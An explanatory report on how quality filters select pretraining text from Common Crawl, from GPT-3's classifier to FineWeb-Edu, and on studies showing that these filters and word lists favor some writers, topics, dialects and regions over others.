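# Quality filtering of Common Crawl and whose writing it favors

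## How does a quality filter choose pages from Common Crawl?

A language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives a typical range of 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for pretraining. Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Developers run the archive through quality filters, which are automatic procedures for selecting pages good enough to train on, and discard most of it.

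Nobody can read billions of pages, so a filter needs a measurable proxy for good writing, and the choice of proxy affects whose writing gets through. In 2022, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3 and found that it gave higher scores to school newspapers from wealthier, more urban and more educated parts of the United States, though nobody had programmed it to do that.

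### What is in the archive

Common Crawl is both a small California nonprofit and the web archive it publishes. Gil Elbaz, a former Google employee, founded the nonprofit in 2007 to give researchers and small companies the kind of web data that only large search engines had. The archive now holds over 300 billion pages and grows by three to five billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a study for the Mozilla Foundation, Baack (2024) found that at least 30 of 47 text-generating models published between 2019 and October 2023 were trained on a filtered version of the archive.

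Common Crawl already omits parts of the web before any quality filter runs. Its crawler ranks web domains by harmonic centrality, a measure of how few links it takes to reach a domain from the rest of the web, and collects more pages from those that rank high. Sites that few others link to are therefore less likely to be included. The archive also leans toward English, partly because the crawler works from the United States and multilingual sites tend to serve it their English version. Facebook and *The New York Times* block the crawler from most or all of their pages. Common Crawl's crawl engineer told Baack that it is "absolutely not true" that the archive contains the entire web.

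Common Crawl offers each page it collects as raw HTML and as extracted plain text, but the plain text includes everything around the main content. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a short *New York Times* list of flea markets from 1990, which appears among a browser warning, search boxes, subscription offers and the newspaper's full menu of sections. Across a sample of about 900,000 pages, Common Crawl's extracted text averaged 6,580 characters a page, compared with 3,227 when a better extraction tool was used.

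Duplication is just as serious a problem. Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019), in *CCNet*, a processing pipeline from Facebook, found that repeated paragraphs made up 70% of the text in a monthly snapshot. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) counted runs of thirteen consecutive items in Common Crawl. The most frequent were rows of dashes and asterisks, and one pattern occurred 11 million times. Less frequent runs included broken HTML, forum menus, PHP error messages and login prompts. Common Crawl also contains spam, including networks of linked junk pages that can trap a crawler.

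Apart from spam, Common Crawl deliberately keeps nearly all of this material. Its director told Baack that a researcher measuring hate speech in a country needs data that includes it, and that classifying content is the job of whoever downloads the data. Developers who train language models on the data are therefore responsible for classifying it.

### Rules, perplexity and classifiers

Developers usually begin by stripping out menus, deleting duplicates and using language identification software to guess which language each page is in. This last step already removes some writing. For the English dataset FineWeb, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024) kept only pages that the software scored at least 0.65 for English.

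The simplest quality filters apply fixed rules. C4, an early and much-used dataset from Google, keeps only lines that end in a punctuation mark. It drops any page that contains a word from a list of "bad words" or a curly bracket, which is usually a sign of computer code. When Penedo and colleagues tried C4's rules one at a time, the punctuation rule alone removed around 30% of all tokens. They replaced it with a milder rule that discards a page if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, which removed about 10%. They chose that cutoff by computing more than fifty statistics on a better and a worse set of pages and looking for places where the two sets diverged. A poem or a chat log might well fail this rule. An advantage of rule-based filters is that anyone can see why a page failed.

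Another approach scores each page by its perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. The CCNet pipeline uses a small model, trained on Wikipedia, that predicts each token from the four before it, so text that reads like Wikipedia gets a low perplexity. The pipeline then sorts the pages of each language into three equal parts, from lowest perplexity to highest, which Wenzek and colleagues call head, middle and tail. They found journalism and other well-written prose in the head, and a lot of junk in the tail, such as pages that were mostly lists of keywords. But the tail also held valid text whose vocabulary was unlike Wikipedia's, such as conversational blog comments and forums full of specialist jargon, so they chose not to delete any pages based on the score. CC-100, a dataset built with the same pipeline, keeps only the low-perplexity text.

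The third kind of filter, and the most important for this report, is a trained classifier, a small model that learns to distinguish ordinary web text from a reference corpus that its developers supply as examples of high quality. Nobody has to write down what quality is, which is both an advantage and a weakness of this method.

### GPT-3's filter, step by step

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes its classifier in about half a page of an appendix. The positive examples came from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and WebText, an OpenAI dataset of web pages linked from Reddit posts with a score of at least three. The negative examples came from unfiltered Common Crawl.

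The classifier learns to guess where a text came from, because its negative examples are a sample of the whole archive, not pages that someone labeled as bad. That sample must include plenty of excellent pages. A high score means that a page resembles the reference texts, so whether it indicates quality depends on those texts.

The classifier also uses very little information about each page. The software splits the page into words, uses a mathematical function called a hash to assign each word to one of a fixed number of slots, and counts the words in each slot. This discards word order, and unrelated words sometimes share a slot. The result is a rough tally of the page's vocabulary, which isn't enough to judge whether the page is accurate or well argued.

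Logistic regression turns this tally into a score. During training it learns a weight for each slot, which tends to be positive if the words there are typical of the reference texts and negative if they are typical of the rest of the web. To score a page, it multiplies each count *x* by its weight *w*, adds the results to a constant *b*, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

*s* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …))

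Brown and colleagues chose pages partly at random instead of discarding every page that scored below a threshold. For each page, the program drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, in which most draws are small and a few are large. It kept the page if the number was greater than 1 − *s*, where *s* is the page's score. They set the distribution's shape parameter, which controls how rare large draws are, to 9.

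The odds follow from a little algebra. The program used the version of the distribution in NumPy, a standard software library, which starts at zero. (The textbook version starts at 1. Every draw would then have beaten 1 − *s*, and the filter would have kept the entire archive.) In NumPy's version the chance that a draw exceeds some number *x* is (1 + *x*)⁻⁹. Putting 1 − *s* in place of *x* gives the chance of keeping a page with score *s*:

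P(keep) = (2 − *s*)⁻⁹

The table gives the odds that the filter keeps a page at several scores, along with the odds for a shape parameter of 3, which The Pile later used.

| Quality score | Chance of being kept, shape 9 (GPT-3) | Chance of being kept, shape 3 (the Pile) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 42% | 75% |
| 0.75 | 13% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 0.6% | 19% |
| 0 | 0.2% | 12.5% |

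In GPT-3's filter, a page's chance of being kept falls steeply near the top of the score range. A page that scores 0.9 is less than half as likely to be kept as one that scores 1, and a page that scores 0.8 has only a 19% chance. Small biases in the score can therefore become large ones in the dataset. If one group of writers typically scores 0.9 and another 0.8, the filter keeps more than twice the share of the first group's pages, even though the classifier rates both groups highly.

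Brown and colleagues wanted mostly high-scoring pages, but they left low-scoring pages some chance to "still include some documents that were out of distribution", meaning pages unlike the reference texts. They picked the value 9 to match the spread of scores the classifier gave to WebText. The random selection gives unusual writing some protection, but not much. Out of a billion pages with a score of 0, about two million would get through.

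The process shrank 41 monthly snapshots of Common Crawl from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, or a little over 1%. Removing near-duplicates cut only about 10% on average, so the classifier must have removed most of the text. GPT-3's training also favored the reference texts, going through Wikipedia 3.4 times and an expanded WebText 2.9 times but covering less than half of the filtered Common Crawl.

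The Pile, an open dataset from the research group EleutherAI, includes a portion of Common Crawl that went through a similar filter. Gao and colleagues used fastText, a fast and simple text classifier, and set it to count pairs of neighboring words as well as single ones. Their positive examples came from OpenWebText2, an open imitation of WebText that also relies on Reddit votes. They kept the lottery but set the shape at 3, which let through 23.9% of the text. GPT-3's setting of 9 would have let through 6.0%. They chose 3 because it produced a dataset of the size they needed, not because of the merits of the extra pages.

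Their figures also suggest that the average web page scores low on such a test. With the shape parameter at 1, even a page scoring 0 has a 50% chance of being kept, yet the filter would have kept only 59% overall. If that 59% is a share of pages, the average score was no higher than about 0.3.

### How the reference texts have changed

Later developers also used a classifier but trained it on different examples. For its first LLaMA model, described in *LLaMA* (2023), Meta used web pages cited as references in Wikipedia articles as the positive examples and random pages as the negative ones. It discarded any page that the classifier did not label as a reference. Wikipedia editors' choice of sources thus replaced Reddit users' preferences as the standard of quality.

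Meta gave no further details of this classifier, so the team that built an open copy of the dataset had to guess. According to *RedPajama* (2024), they collected 38 million links from English Wikipedia, downloaded 300,000 of the linked pages, and trained a fastText classifier on single words. They then dropped every page that scored below 0.25, a threshold again chosen to reach a target size, in this case about as much text as Meta had.

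In DataComp-LM (DCLM), a project for comparing training datasets, Li and colleagues instead chose the reference text by experiment. They tried several, trained a model on the pages selected with each, and kept the one whose model did best on benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions that researchers use to compare models. Half of the chosen text came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and the rest from a Reddit forum called "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations. From the forum they took only questions with at least three comments, and paired each with its top-voted answer if that answer had a score of at least 5. The negative examples were random web pages that had already passed a set of rules. The classifier therefore learned to separate explanatory answers from fairly clean web text, rather than Wikipedia and books from the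 raw archive.

DCLM also selects pages differently, keeping the top-scoring 10% of those that reach the classifier and discarding the rest. Together with the earlier steps, this reduced a pool of 240 trillion tokens to 3.8 trillion, or about 1.6%, which is close to the proportion OpenAI kept in 2020. OpenAI's filter kept some low-scoring pages at random, but DCLM's, like Meta's, does not, so it discards a page just below the cutoff as surely as it discards spam.

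For FineWeb-Edu, released in 2024, Penedo and colleagues used a language model's ratings instead of a reference corpus. They had Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 web pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5, adding one point for each criterion met. A page earns the first point for containing some basic information on an educational topic, even if it also contains advertisements. The third point requires that the page be coherent and introduce "key concepts relevant to school curricula". The fourth requires a clear and consistent writing style, and the fifth requires a text perfectly suited to teaching in primary or grade school. They focused on younger pupils to keep the model from favoring highly technical pages, such as the abstracts of scientific papers.

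Rating all of FineWeb this way would have been a huge job, so the researchers trained a much smaller model to imitate the ratings. They trained it on 410,000 of the rated pages and used the other 50,000 to check it. They rounded its scores to whole numbers and kept every page that scored 3 or more, which left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. On the check pages, the small model's decisions at that threshold had an F1 score of 82%, a measure that combines false alarms and misses. That score measures how well the small model copies Llama 3's ratings, not whether a teacher would agree with either model.

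Filtering remains the general practice in 2026, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, but it is harder to establish which of these recipes are still in use. DCLM's influence is the easiest to trace. In a 2025 revision of their paper, Li and colleagues name WebOrganizer, Nemotron-CC and Olmo 2 as newer work that built on their benchmark or selection methods, though this does not establish that all three use the same classifier. Penedo and colleagues report that the developers of Llama 3 and Phi-3 had already used ratings by a language model on training data that they did not release. Li and colleagues note that even companies that let anyone download their models describe the training data only coarsely, if at all.

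## Whose writing did the GPT-3 filter prefer?

OpenAI's filter gave high scores to pages that resembled Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) argue that a narrow part of the population writes those three kinds of text. They scored student newspapers from across the United States to test whether the filter also favors a narrow group of writers in other text.

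### Who writes the reference texts

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but most editors are men, and relatively few live in rural areas. A small number of editors write most of the content. The subjects are also lopsided. Of the ten people English Wikipedia mentions most often, seven are US presidents, two are prominent figures in Christianity, and the only woman is Queen Victoria. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025) cites a more recent Wikimedia Foundation survey in which 80% of editors worldwide identified as male and 14% as women. Only 3% of US editors were Black, compared with 14.2% of the US population.

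OpenAI never disclosed which books it used, so Gururangan and colleagues looked at Books3, the book collection in the Pile. Books3 appears to come from a torrent file of copyrighted ebooks, and its most common authors are prolific American and British writers of romance, mysteries and children's books, such as Danielle Steel.

WebText isn't public either. In an open copy called OpenWebText, 1% of the 311,000 web domains supply 75% of the documents, and the largest suppliers include the BBC, *The Guardian* and *The New York Times*. In 2018, racial minorities were 37% of the US population but 17% of newsroom staff. The Reddit users whose votes decided which links went into WebText were mostly male, and tended to be young and liberal.

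All this is evidence about who wrote the reference texts. It doesn't establish that a classifier trained on them will give other people's writing lower scores, since a student in a small town could write about an election in much the same words as a BBC reporter. Checking this on Common Crawl itself would be very hard because web pages rarely include information about their authors' backgrounds.

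### The school newspaper test

Student newspapers avoid that problem. Each paper belongs to a school with a known address, so researchers can look up census data on the area and government data on the school. The papers also have similar purposes and readers, while their articles cover topics from prom to presidential elections.

The researchers had predicted this result. Local income affects what a school can spend, so they expected school newspapers in wealthier areas to read more like the professional writing that the filter scores highly.

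The researchers downloaded 1.95 million articles from 2,483 schools whose newspapers used the same website template. They kept articles that US high schools published between 2010 and 2019, and removed photo and video pages and any school with fewer than 100 articles. This left 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools, with at least one school in every state.

OpenAI never released its filter, so the researchers built a replica from the published description. They used 80 million words each from Wikipedia, Books3 and OpenWebText as positive examples, and 240 million words from a September 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl as negative examples. The replica had an F1 score of 90.4% on texts held back from training.

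That score measures how well the replica distinguishes reference texts from random web pages. It doesn't measure how closely the replica's scores match those of OpenAI's filter, and nobody outside the company can check that. The two filters probably differ in at least one way, since the replica counts pairs of neighboring words as well as single words, and OpenAI's description doesn't mention pairs.

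### What raised an article's score

The replica scored a profile of a graduating senior at 0.001. In the profile, the student fondly recalls a "crazy, obnoxious and silly" English class and advises younger students to drink coffee and turn in their work. A news item about Nike choosing the football player Colin Kaepernick for an advertising campaign scored 0.99. Under GPT-3's keep rule, the profile would have a 0.2% chance of entering the training data, and the news item a 91% chance.

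To find out what drives such differences, the researchers ran 10,000 opinion pieces through a topic model, software that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. They then used regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each feature matters while holding the others constant. Below, a point is one hundredth of the scale from 0 to 1.

An article's topic affected its score the most. Articles entirely about Donald Trump and the 2016 election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, those about sports scored 25 points higher, and those about holidays and school dances scored about 6 points lower. Each doubling of an article's length added 9 points, while using words like "I" or "you" lowered the score by about 5. Together these features accounted for about a third of the variation in scores.

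The high-scoring topics are the ones that news sites and Wikipedia cover most, as one would expect from a classifier based on word frequencies. The pronoun result fits this pattern, since encyclopedia articles and news reports mostly avoid the first person.

### Which schools scored higher

The researchers next averaged the scores at each school and compared the averages with local statistics. Average scores rose with home values (a correlation of 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect match) and with the share of adults who had a college degree (0.30). They fell as the rural share of the county's population rose (−0.30) and as the Republican share of its 2016 presidential vote rose (−0.33).

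These characteristics overlap a lot, so the researchers ran a second regression, this time on the 968 schools with usable data. The table's first column gives their main result as the change in a school's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other columns come from two alternative regressions in the appendix, one adding the school's racial makeup and the other adding the county's Republican vote.

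| Difference between schools | Main version | With racial makeup | With party vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| County 100% rural instead of 0% | −0.069 | −0.073 | −0.021 (not significant) |
| 100% of local adults with a degree instead of 0% | 0.059 | 0.049 | 0.067 |
| Each doubling of local home values | 0.010 | 0.007 (not significant) | 0.003 (not significant) |
| Each doubling of student numbers | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
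| Public instead of private | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.017 |
| County vote 100% Republican instead of 0% | – | – | −0.114 |
| Share of variation explained (R²) | 0.140 | 0.152 | 0.164 |

The researchers acknowledge that each of these effects is modest. Doubling the price of the houses around a school goes with an increase of one point. But schools often differ in several of these ways at once, and then the effects add up.

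Suppose one school is in an entirely urban county and 60% of the adults nearby have degrees, while another is in an entirely rural county and 20% do. The urban school also has four times as many students, and homes near it cost four times as much. Quadrupling is the same as doubling twice, so if the schools are otherwise alike, the main version of the regression predicts a gap of

0.069 + (0.4 × 0.059) + (2 × 0.010) + (2 × 0.006) ≈ 0.125

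or about 12.5 points in the urban school's favor. More than half of that comes from the urban-rural difference.

If an article's score rose by 12.5 points, from 0.30 to 0.425, its chance of being kept under GPT-3's rule would roughly double, from 0.8% to 1.7%.

This arithmetic is only illustrative, because a school's average score doesn't determine how many of its articles survive. If every article from a school scored 0.30, the filter would keep 0.8% of them. If 30% of the articles scored 1 and the rest scored 0, the average would be the same, but the filter would keep about 30%. Gururangan and colleagues reported average scores but not survival rates, so the real gap in surviving articles could be much larger or smaller than a factor of two.

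### How well the school result holds up

The effects of education and school size stay significant in all three versions of the regression. Home values, the measure of wealth, lose significance when the researchers add either racial makeup or party vote, and the rural share loses significance when they add party vote. Rural counties tend to vote Republican, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

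The researchers left party vote out of their main analysis because they thought the 2016 election was unusual, and because wealth and geography seemed more likely than parents' politics to affect how students write. That is a reasonable judgment call, but the version with party vote explains slightly more of the variation. Public schools also scored higher than private ones, which fits a little awkwardly with wealth as an explanation.

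School newspapers from poorer and more rural places scored lower on average, and a developer who only wants to know whose pages a filter will remove can use that pattern whatever causes it. The claim that wealth has an effect of its own, separate from education and the other factors, is less certain.

In the regression, a school's score had no significant link to its share of Black or Hispanic students. Schools with more Asian students scored higher, but the researchers suspect this partly reflects wealth, since those schools also tend to be in areas with more expensive homes.

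The main version explains only 14% of the variation between schools, so the characteristics in the table don't account for most of the difference between high-scoring and low-scoring papers. Gururangan and colleagues reply that any link to demographics is notable because the classifier's only input is the text. That's a fair point, but it doesn't explain which features of the text produce the link.

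The study's biggest omission is that the school regression doesn't control for topic or length. Urban and rural students might write differently about the same topics, or they might just write about different topics. The effects of topic are easily large enough that different topics alone could explain the difference. Going by the figures for opinion pieces, a school paper that switched a third of its articles from holidays and dances to the election would gain about 13 points, more than the whole gap in the example above.

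Whether the cause is topic or style, the filter is less likely to keep rural students' writing. If the cause is topic, the training data mainly loses writing about everyday local life, and a developer could restore some of it by selecting pages separately within each topic. That wouldn't help much if the cause is style.

The sample is also limited to newspapers that used a template from one company, School Newspapers Online, which hosts over 2,000 student journalism sites, according to *SNO offers easy way for teachers to go online*. Many schools have no online newspaper. Bobkowski, Goodman and Bowen surveyed 1,023 public high schools in 2011 for *Student media in U.S. secondary schools* and found that 64% had a newspaper and 27% of those newspapers were available online, so about one public high school in six had an online newspaper. Smaller and poorer schools were less likely to have a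 newspaper, and also somewhat less likely to have one online.

The sample therefore probably misses many of the poorest schools. It may also miss some of the richest, which can afford their own websites. Gururangan and colleagues speculate that adding the missing schools would continue the trends they found, but nobody has the data to check. Their figures also describe places, not students, and a single ZIP code can contain both a rich school and a poor one.

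Later writers sometimes drop these qualifications. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites the study for the general claim that filters built on Wikipedia and OpenWebText prefer writing from cities and from richer, better-educated places. The study tested one replica of one filter on student journalism, and its authors warn that the findings may not apply to other kinds of text, such as social media.

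### Does the score track other kinds of quality?

A defender of the filter could argue that students at well-funded schools get more help with their writing, so their articles are better. Gururangan and colleagues didn't have anyone grade the school articles, which would have been the most direct test, but they did compare the filter's scores with three outside standards.

The first was factual accuracy. They scored 9,900 articles from news outlets with a good record for accuracy and 7,700 from outlets with a poor one, and found no significant difference between their scores (p = 0.085). A small sample is unlikely to explain this result, because the test would have detected a gap of little more than two percentage points between the shares of each group falling below any given score. One article claiming that Germany was starving unvaccinated people to death scored 0.93.

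They also scored 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, which human examiners had already graded. The filter's scores had a correlation of just 0.12 with those grades. The essay question affected the scores far more. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are averaged 0.74, while essays on whether understanding ideas matters more than learning facts averaged 0.04. Question and grade together explained 71% of the variation in the filter's scores, whereas the grade alone would explain less than 2%.

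Lastly, they scored books that had won a Pulitzer Prize. Nonfiction and novels did fairly well, but poetry and plays scored lower than the self-published novels in BookCorpus, another common source of training text. Some of the prizewinners came from Books3, which had also supplied positive examples for the classifier, so if anything those books had an advantage.

OpenAI never claimed that its filter could detect truth or literary merit. The filter was meant to separate useful text from menus, spam and error messages, and a tool can do that well while being useless for ranking two competent essays. But the keep rule does rank competent pages against each other, and it is much more likely to keep some than others. These comparisons make it hard to argue that the lower-ranked pages are worse in any sense that a teacher or an editor would recognize.

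The researchers point out that the outside standards are also biased. By one count, white authors had won 84% of Pulitzer Prizes since 1918, and men had also won 84%.

### Language ideology

The researchers' broader conclusion draws on the sociolinguistic concept of a language ideology, a set of shared, often unspoken beliefs about which ways of using language are better. A familiar example is the belief that one variety of a language is inherently clearer or more correct than the others. People have long used this belief to justify looking down on those who speak differently, including people who learned English as a second language.

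Gururangan and colleagues argue that anyone who picks a reference corpus adopts a language ideology, intentionally or not. By choosing Wikipedia, books and popular web pages, OpenAI in effect treated the writing of wealthy, urban and educated people as more valuable for training, which the researchers call an unintended consequence.

They don't think a neutral filter is possible. Nobody can collect a random sample of everything people write, so every corpus involves choices about what to include, and the right choices depend on what the model is for. A filter that suits a model for summarizing news might work poorly for one that has to understand teenagers' messages.

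If every corpus reflects an ideology, though, saying so about one corpus is not much of a criticism. The useful part of the argument is the measurement, which lets developers see the drawbacks of a given choice and decide whether they can defend it.

At a minimum, the researchers want developers to document what they include and why, even if the reason is only that a source was easy to get or improved the model's test results. They suggest a standard set of tests for comparing filters and a closer look at the text that filters throw away. They also encourage developers to seek out writing by underrepresented people and in more genres, or to give up on building a general-purpose corpus.

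This advice is still relevant, since *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) describes filtering by classifier as "a cornerstone of many prominent datasets". But the study of GPT-3's filter doesn't show how much developers would gain by following the advice. The researchers trained no language model, and without access to GPT-3's training data they could not say how the filter's preferences affected the finished model.

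Testing filters for demographic bias requires information about who wrote what, and Gururangan and colleagues warn that gathering this on a large scale would amount to invasive surveillance. Their own study raised the problem on a small scale, because most of the writers were minors who had not agreed to take part. The researchers kept the articles private and released only the average score and demographic data for each school.

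## Do other filters favor the same kinds of writing?

Some developers avoided quality classifiers because they feared this kind of bias. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on its Gopher model, warns that a classifier trained on "gold" text such as Wikipedia could favor one demographic group or erase some dialects. DeepMind filtered its web pages with fixed rules instead. But later studies found that rules, word lists and language identification also favor some kinds of writing, which only partly overlap with the kinds GPT-3's filter favors.

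### Rules instead of classifiers

Gopher's rules require a page to have between 50 and 100,000 words, an average word length of 3 to 10 characters, and at least two of eight very common words, such as "the" and "with". Other rules limit bullet points, ellipses, hash symbols and repeated text. DeepMind considered ranking pages by perplexity but decided against it, partly because repetitive text can score well and partly because of the risk of bias.

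Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, adopted Gopher's rules under the heading "neutral filtering". They avoided machine learning at every step except language identification. That step used a classifier trained on Wikipedia and removed about half of all pages. Most of those pages were presumably in other languages or contained no real text, but such classifiers also reject some English pages.

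*Dolma* (2024), which introduced an open dataset of three trillion tokens, also relies on rules and cites the same arguments against classifiers. Guilherme Penedo, the first author of the RefinedWeb paper, did not stick to this position. He was also the first author of the 2024 paper that introduced FineWeb-Edu and its classifier.

Wanting to avoid bias is a good reason to choose rules, but it isn't evidence that the rules are unbiased.

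### What a list of bad words removes

The clearest evidence against a simple rule comes from C4's list of "bad words", which was originally meant to keep offensive words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues rebuilt C4 without the list and sorted 100,000 of the pages it had removed into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics.

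Dodge and colleagues also used software trained on 60 million tweets and US census data to estimate which variety of English each page was in. The list removed 42% of the pages that the software labeled as African American Language, the rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use. It removed 32% of pages in Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. One reason is that the list applies regardless of context. For example, it includes a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed and that people find less offensive when a Black speaker uses it. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using such lists.

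A later count was close to theirs. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the same dialect software and found 447,032 pages of African American Language in C4 without the word list and 280,604 with it, a drop of 37%. Dropping the list would recover a large share of the removed pages, but the dialect would still make up only 0.11% of the dataset.

A trained classifier can sometimes do better than a word list. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) compared four filters for harmful content on Common Crawl sentences that at least one of them had flagged. C4's word list flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans, while a toxicity classifier used for Dolma flagged 8.1%. The list also flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two linguistics students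 reviewed 500 sentences, chosen to include many on which the filters disagreed, and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. However, the study looked at which groups the sentences mention, and the writers may not belong to those groups.

### Ten filters and ten million websites

Many websites have an "about" page that describes their owner, which helps make up for the lack of information about who writes the web. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million sites with such pages. They used software to extract each site's topic and location, whether it belonged to a person or an organization, and any occupation or other social role that a person claimed. They then ran ten filters on another randomly chosen page from each site.

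The study covers many more filters and kinds of writing than the school newspaper study, but it isn't an independent check, because Suchin Gururangan co-authored both and it reuses the 2022 replica of GPT-3's filter. Six of its ten filters are quality filters: four classifiers, a perplexity filter trained on Wikipedia, and Gopher's rules. The other four identify English. The four classifiers share a design and the same negative examples, so differences between them should come from their reference texts.

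The researchers considered a developer who keeps only the top-scoring 10% of pages and one who discards only the bottom 10%. If a person's role made no difference, each classifier would keep about 10% of every group in the first case and discard about 10% in the second. The table shows some of the roles furthest from 10%.

| Classifier's reference texts | Kept most often when only the top 10% stays | Removed most often when the bottom 10% goes |
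|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit (GPT-3 replica) | Correspondents 38%, game developers 37% | Home inspectors 33%, realtors 24% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | Game developers 43%, game designers 39% | Home inspectors 31%, residential specialists 27% |
| Pages cited on Wikipedia | Correspondents 32%, mayors 30% | Quilters 25%, home inspectors 24% |
| Wikipedia | Laureates 35%, sopranos 33% | Wedding planners 21%, home inspectors 20% |

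These classifiers act largely as topic filters. The three trained partly or wholly on pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia gave high scores to news sites, while the one trained on Wikipedia alone favored research, film and music. In a regression that included topic, continent, page length and type of owner, many topics had stronger effects on the quality scores than the other characteristics. Pages that used more job-specific vocabulary scored even higher in occupations that a filter already favored, but scored no higher, or lower, in the lowest-scoring occupations.

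The school newspaper study left open whether rural students' articles scored lower because of their topics or their style. Lucy and colleagues' results suggest that topic matters more, but don't settle the question, because their study didn't compare rich and poor or urban and rural places within the United States.

Pages by people in less prestigious occupations also scored slightly lower on all four classifiers and on the perplexity filter. But prestige is a poor guide to how a particular occupation scores. Realtors are not among the least prestigious occupations, yet the GPT-3 replica put 24% of their pages in its bottom tenth.

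Two other results don't fit the criticism that filters favor the powerful. The researchers found no significant link between a country's gross domestic product and its sites' scores. The filters also generally favored individuals over organizations, though the researchers had expected the opposite because organizations can afford editors. Gopher's rules, for example, removed 28.3% of organizations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. This is partly because organizations run most of the shopping and product sites, which score badly. But even within a topic, nearly every filter was more likely to remove organizations' pages, which tend to be shorter and more repetitive. This counts against the idea that filters reward professional polish, which is roughly how Gururangan and colleagues had explained the higher scores of newspapers at wealthier schools.

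Gopher's rules also favored some kinds of sites over others. They removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion but only 19% from sites about law, and 42% of jewelry designers' pages but 16% of counselors'. These differences may be less unfair than they sound. The researchers read a sample of pages from fashion sites and online stores and found that those with low scores for English were mostly lists of products, whose original content may have been largely visual.

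### English pages from Asia

Location made the most difference in language identification, the step that the RefinedWeb developers exempted from their ban on machine learning. CLD2, a widely used language identifier, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, even though another program had already classified all of these pages as probably English.

Topic explains part of this gap, since 29% of the Eastern Asian sites belonged to a low-scoring group about industrial products and equipment. But Asia still had the lowest scores of any continent on all four language-identification programs after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic and length. They suggest this is because the programs sometimes mistake English for another language when a passage is full of foreign names, and because some pages really do mix languages or print a translation next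 to the English. If someone in Shanghai writes a page in English and adds a Chinese version, a filter may therefore remove both versions.

Gopher's rules treated regions more evenly, removing between 26% of pages (Northern Europe) and 31% (Eastern Asia). A developer worried about geographic bias would probably gain more from fixing language identification than from replacing the quality filter.

Better location data may help. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) used web addresses to assign regions to pages in FineWeb and its multilingual successor. They could label only about a quarter of the 30.9 billion pages, and a web address is weak evidence of where an author lives. The labels also cover only pages that survived filtering, so they can't show which regions lost the most.

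### Ratings by a language model

A developer can also ask a language model to judge quality, as with FineWeb-Edu. *QuRating* (2024) describes a similar system in which GPT-3.5 compared pairs of texts on four criteria: writing style, facts and trivia, educational value, and the expertise a reader needs. A smaller model then learned to score pages on each criterion. The developers tested the system on the AboutMe data by selecting 10% of the pages. The selection was partly random, so a high score made a page more likely to be selected but did not guarantee it.

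Each criterion mostly favored the kinds of writers one would expect. Selecting for required expertise kept 22% of pages by postdoctoral fellows but 6% of those by quilters and by people who described themselves as "mommy". Pages by people in several other conventionally female roles, such as manicurist and beauty therapist, also did badly on expertise or facts. Selecting for educational value disfavored bands, DJs and drummers. Geography mattered less, although the writing-style criterion slightly favored European sites.

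The developers asked for some of these preferences, since research pages do require more expertise than quilting pages. Others look like mistakes. Some pages scored high for educational value because they were about schools or universities, even though they taught the reader nothing.

*QuRating* reports slightly more balanced results than *AboutMe* does for the filters it tests, but the comparison isn't quite fair because *AboutMe* kept only the highest-scoring pages. When the QuRating developers did the same, the imbalances became far larger. How developers use the scores can therefore matter as much as how the filter computes them, and both DCLM and FineWeb-Edu use strict thresholds.

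### African American Language in modern datasets

Deas and colleagues looked for African American Language in 12 open datasets and found very little. Dialect-detection software identified it in 0.007% of documents in RedPajama, the open copy of LLaMA's training data, and in 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu. The highest share was 0.18%, in a second version of RedPajama with relatively little filtering.

Comparing FineWeb-Edu with the full FineWeb gives a rough idea of the educational classifier's effect. Pages identified as being in the dialect made up about 0.03% of a sample of FineWeb, some thirty times their share of FineWeb-Edu. Part of that drop may be harmless or even desirable, because many of the pages weren't really in the dialect.

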